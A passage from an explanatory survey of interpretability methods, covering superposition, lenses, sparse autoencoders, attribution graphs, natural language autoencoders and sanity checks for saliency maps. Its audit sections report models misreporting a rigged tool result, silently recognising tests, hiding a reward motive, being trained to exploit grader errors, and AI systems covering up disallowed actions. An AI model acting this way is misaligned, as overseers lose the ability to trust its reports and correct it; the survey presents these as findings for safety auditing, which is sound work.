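and treating negative results as zero. This gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a car, even though unit 1 responds to both.

The scheme fails when concepts occur together. If a picture contains a cat and also the concept that uses units 3 and 4, all four units are on, so all six concepts seem to be present. Packing therefore works only for things that rarely appear together, which would explain why a unit might combine cats with cars.

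If the theory is right, investigators can learn little about a unit's purpose from what it responds to until they separate the concepts mixed together in it. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) does this by identifying the circuits (connected groups of units) behind a unit's different responses and splitting the unit accordingly. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a much larger set of internal features, are also meant to separate concepts.

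### The classic evidence reconsidered

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread this evidence, which he had helped to produce. In 2020 he and Chris Olah published what became the standard example of superposition, a circuit in Inception-V1 that seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog units. He now says that no later unit reads the combination back out, although the theory requires one to, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

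Nick Cammarata now explains the cat and car unit as a detector of V shapes. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays from fireboats also excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The earlier mistake came partly from activation maximisation. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that the optimisation tended to add whiskers and fur, which people mistook for the unit's real subject. Cammarata's team kept the optimisation closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppressed the unit most.

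According to 高, the supposed dog units respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. The team checked this by tracing the signal through the network and cutting connections, which is stronger evidence than a new set of pictures.

Cammarata thinks most units with several meanings arise from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit starts responding to things related to what it already responds to, and then to things related to those. In one of his illustrations, a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli, which seems unrelated to the flowers unless the steps between them are known.

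The two theories predict different results when a network has too few units. Under superposition, each unit should respond to more unrelated things, while under Cammarata's theory it should respond to a broader category. Cammarata cut one layer of Inception-V1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He reports that all 10 were readable, and that one unit for curves and rings had replaced 10 that each detected curves at a different angle. This fits his theory, but this is an early layer, where many of the patterns are closely related. Shrinking a late layer, which has to handle both cats and cars, would be a harder test.

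When researchers first studied Inception-V1, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata trained versions with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the last layer's units easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a single unit covered many kinds of car in small versions, while separate units covered particular kinds in large ones.

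The jump from almost none to nearly all probably came from improvements in both the visualisation tools and the network. The architecture must account for some of it, since Cammarata still gets messy late layers when he retrains the original design. This limits the practical benefit for now, because an investigator has to explain the network that made the decision, which may be an older one. "Easy to interpret" is also a judgement, and a category as broad as "V shapes" needs testing on new images to make sure it isn't just a description that fits after the fact.

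Other researchers have been cautious. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. None of these comments offers another explanation for the image results, and a more detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), reports measurements only for language models. Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis and accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

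### Switching a unit off

Even a clear picture of what a unit responds to helps explain a decision only if the unit affected the output. Investigators test this by setting the unit's activation to zero, running the same photograph through the rest of the network and comparing the new output with the original.

In many image networks, each class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so a unit's effect there is easy to calculate. Suppose a unit that responds to pointed ears has an activation of 3 for a photograph that the network labels "dog", with a weight of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.6 for "wolf". Switching it off lowers the dog score by 1.5 and the wolf score by 1.8. The unit raised the wolf score more than the dog score, so it counted slightly against the final label. For units in earlier layers, the investigator has to run the network to find the effect.

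Zero can be a poor replacement if the unit is rarely inactive, because later layers then receive activations unlike any they had in training. The unit's average activation over other photographs may be a better choice. An unchanged label also doesn't prove that the pattern was unimportant, because several units may detect it, just as either "lottery" or "prize" was enough for the spam filter. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. Investigators should also switch off groups of units that respond to the same thing.

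An investigator would need two experiments to show that a V shape led the network to label a photograph "car". The first is to edit the V shape out of the photograph, which should lower the activation of the unit thought to detect it. The second is to switch that unit off and run the network on the original photograph. This should lower the score for "car" relative to other classes, and by more than switching off other equally active units does.

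## Reading the internal states of a language model

A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of activations, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the values in this list, and the model converts the final values into a raw score for each possible next token. The residual stream holds what the earlier layers have computed, but as thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Researchers have built tools that translate these numbers into words or trace how one part of the network affects another, though the results often look sensible even when they are wrong.

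### Attention maps

The oldest of these tools uses attention weights, which set how much information a layer takes from each earlier token. Researchers used to display the weights as a heat map over the text and present the map as the reason for the output.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, using small networks with a single attention layer. The weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. For many texts, they also found a very different set of weights that gave almost the same prediction.

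Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time and kept the rest of the network fixed, so a trained network might never produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights, then gave each set of weights to a simpler model. The original weights helped the simpler model more than the alternatives did, so they contained information about the task.

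An attention layer multiplies each token's attention weight by the value the token supplies, so even informative weights don't measure a token's contribution on their own. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. The first token contributes 0.08 and the second 0.4, but a heat map of the weights would highlight the first. By the middle layers of a large model, a token's activations also contain information from other tokens, so a high weight on a word may have little to do with that word.

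### Lenses that turn a middle layer into words

A language model uses a matrix W to convert the final layer's activations into raw scores for possible next words. In 2020, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied this matrix to earlier layers and called the method the logit lens. It often shows the eventual answer moving up the rankings several layers before the end. But the method relies on every layer representing information in the same way as the final layer, and it tends to produce unrelated words in early layers.

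Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, published in July 2026, corrects for this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how researchers compute it. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations h at one token t would change the final layer's activations at that token and every later token t′. They then average these slopes over 1,000 prompts:

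J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

reading = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activations as the model does before its output, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. The slopes are averaged because those from a single prompt would mix this general tendency with how the model happens to use the activations in that prompt. Anthropic describes the words as what the model could talk about if asked, not necessarily what it is about to write.

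When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it simply counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other prompts, the lens showed signs that the model had noticed a bug in some code or recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well before, so the representations had affected what it did.

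The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. The slopes are also averages over other prompts, so they may not reflect how the model uses the same activations in the prompt under study.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some readings were wrong because certain token positions have very noisy slopes, which corrupted the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, fits a separate matrix to each cluster of similar activations and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It also uses layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

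### Sparse autoencoders

A lens can only use the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns its own set of internal features, each with a direction dᵢ, and rewrites the activations h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ × dᵢ

Here b is a constant and fᵢ ≥ 0 measures how active feature i is. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ × Σ fᵢ, that pushes most fᵢ to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the approximation of the activations less accurate.

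The features come without labels, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most and ask a person or a language model what the texts have in common. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. When they increased its activation, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which confirmed that the feature affected the model's answers.

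A label based on the texts that most activate a unit can depend on which texts the researchers searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed this for single units and combinations of units in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated a unit most seemed to share a clear meaning within one dataset, but the top sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. Checking the label on a different kind of text guards against mistaking a pattern in one dataset for the unit's general meaning.

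A label can fit a feature well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Labels for the resulting features scored about as well on automated tests as labels for features from trained models. A random network still passes along which words it received, and words have patterns of their own, so a readable feature may reflect the text and not anything the model learned to compute. Running the same procedure on a random network is a useful control.

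In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), a Google DeepMind team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts. A simple linear classifier trained directly on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. Classifiers restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar prompts. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes its wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, discusses a study of models that recognise when they are being tested, in which the successful method was to subtract the activations for one prompt from those for another.

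These results remove one of the main reasons to trust the features without further tests. They don't show that the features are meaningless, since a feature can be real and still be a poor detector.

### Which internal features matter

Attribution methods can score a model's internal features as well as words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, with a sparse autoencoder of 32,768 features. They trained classifiers to use these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and scored each feature with SHAP. They then increased the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

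The table shows the rank correlation between each set of scores, averaged over many reviews, and the measured effects of 116 features.

| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP weakly predicted the size of an effect, but neither of its correlations with direction was distinguishable from zero. The classifier's weights predicted direction much better. Averaging probably explains much of the difference. In a linear classifier, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and the average activation. Over many reviews, these differences nearly cancel out, so the sign of the average Shapley value depends mostly on chance. For single sentences, SHAP still weakly predicted direction,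 with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

The attribution methods agreed far more closely with one another than with the measured effects, so their agreement did not confirm that the attributions were accurate. For the small neural network, correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. When they added a positive or negative clause, the attributions ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they deleted a sentence's one emotional word, the figure was 52%.

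The test is somewhat unfair to SHAP because SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2. The "wonderful" and "awful" scores were a rough measure, moving in the expected direction for only 70% of the added clauses and 77% of the deleted words. But anyone who explains a classifier to learn about the underlying language model risks the same mismatch.

### Attribution graphs

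Attribution graphs try to show how internal features lead to one another and finally to an answer. Anthropic researchers introduced them in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. They build a graph in four steps:

1. Train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what a layer's units will add to the residual stream, instead of copying the activations it receives.
2. For one prompt, build a replacement model that uses the transcoder's features in place of the original units. Copy the attention weights from the real run, and add an error term for whatever the features miss, so that the output is exactly the same.
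3. Calculate how much each active feature directly contributes to every later feature and to the answer. With attention held fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.

In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out Texas as an intermediate step, although the prompt never named it.

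The researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small part of what the model did. Because the method copies the attention weights, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The replacement model might also reach the same answer by a different route from the original, so researchers still need to test connections in the graph on the original model.

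### Natural language autoencoders

Graphs and feature lists take skill to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that produces ordinary text instead. It has two modules, both made from copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser writes a description of the activations for one token. The activation reconstructor then estimates those activations from the description alone.

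Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measure accuracy as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the copy is no better than always guessing the average activations, and a score of 1 means the copy is perfect. The evaluated versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

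This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser produces nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short pieces of text. To check for hidden codes in the descriptions, they paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

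#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions kept referring to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not change the language of the answer. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and later found such examples in the data.

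In another case, the model had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive.

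The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without writing this down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems in the popular coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

These percentages depend on the counting rule. The researchers read 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. If the tool wrongly reported a test on 0.5% of tokens, about 22% of responses would be counted by chance. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are much rarer, but the figures are still useful only for comparisons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the same, and support the comparisons with two further experiments. Changing the activations to strengthen or weaken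 the idea of a test raised or lowered the measured rate as expected. Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same.

The tool can also miss things. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested more often than the tool's descriptions did. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit statement of this suspicion showed no sign of it.

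The researchers then tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. An AI auditor without access to the training data found this hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used natural language autoencoders. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned the habits but never the motive.

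#### False claims in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model just read. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description included a source that the passage never mentioned. In the version for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% for particular people or things and 24% for details. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no equivalent source for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

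A natural language autoencoder can reconstruct a model's internal states well even when most of its descriptions are false. Outside researchers trained two of them for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one from normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but only 7.6% of the first one's claims and 0.7% of the second one's were true. Training had lowered the first one's share of true claims from 21%.

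One likely reason is that much of the reconstruction depends on the last part of the description, which covers the final token, and even the false summaries usually quoted that token correctly. The rest of the text can then be wrong with little effect on the reconstruction. The result may not fully apply to large models, because the Opus 4.6 version was far more accurate. Training did soon remove an irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage that the researchers had added to every starting summary.

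The tool also requires a lot of computation. It writes hundreds of tokens for each token it explains, so Anthropic considers it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript.

### The return to single units

All these translations add errors, which is one reason some researchers have gone back to the model's original neurons. They had turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, as some do in image networks. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an explanation based on neurons needs no more parts than one based on sparse autoencoder features.

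In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in the chosen experts for every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most units have a single function, or one that matters much more than the rest.

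AI agents wrote a description of each unit studied, and another model used it to predict whether the unit would respond strongly to a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, so even a vague description could do well. In a harder test, the unit was switched off and its strong activations were replaced with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions could also be used to write new texts that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

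The sparsity looks less impressive in absolute numbers. inneratom-ai measured how many units 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one unit per second, a person would need more than three days to read the units for a single token in the largest model. Goodfire's 92.2% also leaves out an expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active units under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%.

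Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked at what units add to the output instead of what makes them respond. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two prompts that have little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on what activates the unit doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A unit that seems to have several meanings may therefore have only one effect, and labels based on inputs alone can miss it.

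The companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single units to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Units therefore seem a reasonable place to start, especially as they require no extra training, but a specialised classifier is still the better choice for detection when labelled data is available.

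### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Over the previous year, the team had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason to read a model's internal states is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, checking a model's stated reasons will catch fewer problems, so Lindsey wants better ways to monitor activations directly. Investigators also need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried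 to cover up disallowed actions.

A readable label or description of a model's activations is only a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such descriptions by asking Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while including a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, while a random change to the activations had less effect.

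A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. When the researchers used the same method to make a poem end in "mouse" instead of "rabbit", they succeeded only about half the time. In the other cases, the description might have been wrong, or the model might have stored its plan in another layer or spread it over several tokens. An investigator should repeat the intervention at other layers and tokens before rejecting a description.

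## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers can rarely check an explanation of a real black box against the correct explanation, because the correct one is usually unknown. Comparing several methods doesn't solve this problem, since methods can disagree because they answer different questions or agree because they share a flaw. Researchers can still test an explanation for particular kinds of error, starting with the tests that take the least work.

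### Repeating the explanation

Methods that rely on random samples should give nearly the same answer with a new random seed. If an analyst estimates the refused applicant's Shapley values from zero by sampling feature orders, the estimate for income typically differs from the true value of 0.75 by about 0.08 with 10 orders and about 0.008 with 1,000. If two runs rank the features differently, the analyst needs more samples. Integrated Gradients and TreeSHAP use no random samples, so changing the seed does not affect their results.

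The analyst can also change the input very slightly and explain it again. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation under any small change δ:

max-sensitivity = max over small δ of ‖explanation(x + δ) − explanation(x)‖

They tried five random changes per input, so the true maximum could be higher.

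An explanation can change sharply between similar inputs and still be correct for each one. For a model that outputs min(x₁, x₂), the gradient is (1, 0) when the inputs are 1 and 1.01, and (0, 1) when they are 1.01 and 1, because the output always equals the smaller input. The analyst therefore shouldn't apply the explanation of one case to similar cases.

A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues gradually replaced the weights of an image network with random numbers, the max-sensitivity of Integrated Gradients started at 0.29, rose as high as 0.45 and ended at 0.32. For a text classifier, it fell from 0.33 to 0.28. Explanations of the fully randomised networks were therefore about as stable as explanations of the trained ones.

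### Randomising the weights or the labels

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images, so its heat maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

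Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, even though this combined map helped people most in Selvaraju and colleagues' study. Guided Backpropagation works like an ordinary gradient calculation but sets negative slopes to zero at every ReLU unit on the way back. In the weight test, its maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network.

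The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high. But when they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues traced the outline to the step that multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the reference. That distance is the same for every network. Leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the similarity between the maps. On text, randomising the layers changed the explanations with or without the multiplication, because the method sums scores over the many numbers that represent each word, and the pattern cancels out. Analysts should therefore compare signed scores, and they can't assume that a result for images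 also holds for text.

#### Objections to the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map might too, so the two can look alike even if the method is sound.

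Researchers designed tasks in which the correct map would differ between networks. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and gave different maps for a random network.

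This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is entirely independent of the network. But for an ordinary photograph of a single object, the map still can't show whether the network has learned anything about that object.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that random noise gets an almost perfect score. Researchers often compare maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. One factor in its formula is

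(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. If a method produces fresh noise each time, the covariance is about zero, and so is the similarity. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as plain gradients.

The other problem is that randomising only the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers discard information about the surface of a lake, changing the layers above can't make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In one network with connections that skip layers, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated.

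Binder and his colleagues also compared the weight randomisation test with an occlusion test, which measured how fast the network's confidence fell as they blurred the highest-scoring regions. Guided Backpropagation and LRP did much better than the gradient methods on the occlusion test and worse on the randomisation test. Binder helped to invent LRP, so he has a stake in this dispute, but the argument about noise follows from the formula.

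#### Revised versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revisions. Smooth MPRT averages the explanations of 50 noisy copies of an input before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. This made gradient methods look worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another.

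Efficient MPRT doesn't compare maps directly. It measures how much more disordered the scores become when the whole network is random:

result = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy here is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in each range. Suppose 70% of a map's scores fall in one range and 10% in each of three others, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly across the four ranges, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the result is 0.47. Pure noise has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so its result is about zero and it no longer gets the best result.

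No method did best on every network and dataset that Hedström and colleagues tried. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a fully random one, analysts shouldn't use that map to explain what the trained network learned. If the maps differ, the method's output depends on the weights, but it may still describe them incorrectly.

### Deleting or keeping the top features

If an explanation has found the features that matter, removing them should change the output a lot. To draw a deletion curve, an analyst removes features one by one, starting with the highest score, and records the output each time. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation does. Two simpler measures use only the top features:

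comprehensiveness = output for the full input − output without the top features

sufficiency = output for the full input − output for the top features alone

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency.

These tests only require querying the model, but which explanation does better can depend on the value that replaces a removed feature. The bank example, which uses invented numbers, shows this. Explanation A gives the refused applicant's Shapley values relative to zero: 1.0 for tenure, 0.75 for income and 0.25 for savings. Explanation B gives them relative to the average applicant: 0.5 for tenure, 0 for savings and −1.0 for income. The applicant's score is 2.0 before any feature is removed.

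| Replacement value | Explanation | Score after one, two and three deletions | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | B | 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (average) | A | 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 (average) | B | 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1.83 |

Both explanations are correct, but each scores better than the other when the deletion test uses its own reference. The test should therefore use the replacement that matches the question the explanation is meant to answer, but it can't be used to choose that question.

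#### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Deletion also creates inputs unlike the training data, which can lower the output by itself. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their image network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the pictures still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

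Their solution, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has three steps:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. A larger fall counts in the method's favour.

On three image datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking and often did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: one squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

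Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but the model being tested then differs from the one being explained. Suppose an X-ray network relies on a hospital marker, although the lungs also show the disease. A correct explanation would highlight the marker. After the marker was removed, the retrained network would learn to use the lungs and stay accurate, so the correct explanation would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every feature carrying the same information is gone, and recommend testing several levels of removal. ROAR is therefore better at finding where the data contain information than at finding what one network uses.

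*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports another flaw in ROAR. Blurring a finished heat map improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add any information about the network. Blurring also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant that fills in the removed pixels from their surroundings.

This is probably because blurring makes the test remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels, which destroys more of the picture. Removing a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds left retrained networks 71% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them only 28% accurate. This may also partly explain why the two SmoothGrad variants did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants tended to remove whole objects. An analyst should compare an explanation with random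 regions of similar size and shape, not just with random pixels.

#### Controlling how many words remain

In 2024 Zhao and Shan introduced soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness for testing attributions on language models. Both treat each word's attribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a probability. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with that probability, blanks out the rest and measures how closely the model's next-word probabilities match those for the full text. Soft comprehensiveness removes each word with that probability and measures how much the next-word probabilities change. Higher values are better for both.

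Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can do well on soft sufficiency just by giving every word a high score, because the model then keeps more of the text. On film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. Random scores ranked second of eight on soft sufficiency, at 0.132, while most of the real methods got less than 0.09.

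To correct this, they raise every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average over the m words equals a fixed share π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 1.07. With π set to 0.5, the correction takes the square root of the second method's scores, which makes them identical to the first's. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

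After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models Huang and Chan tested, which suggests their earlier success came from keeping more words. But no real method clearly led on sufficiency. On one dataset of short film reviews, most beat random scores only when more than about half the words remained. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on Llama-3.1-8B, including attention weights. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, though on one it led by only 0.520 to 0.517.

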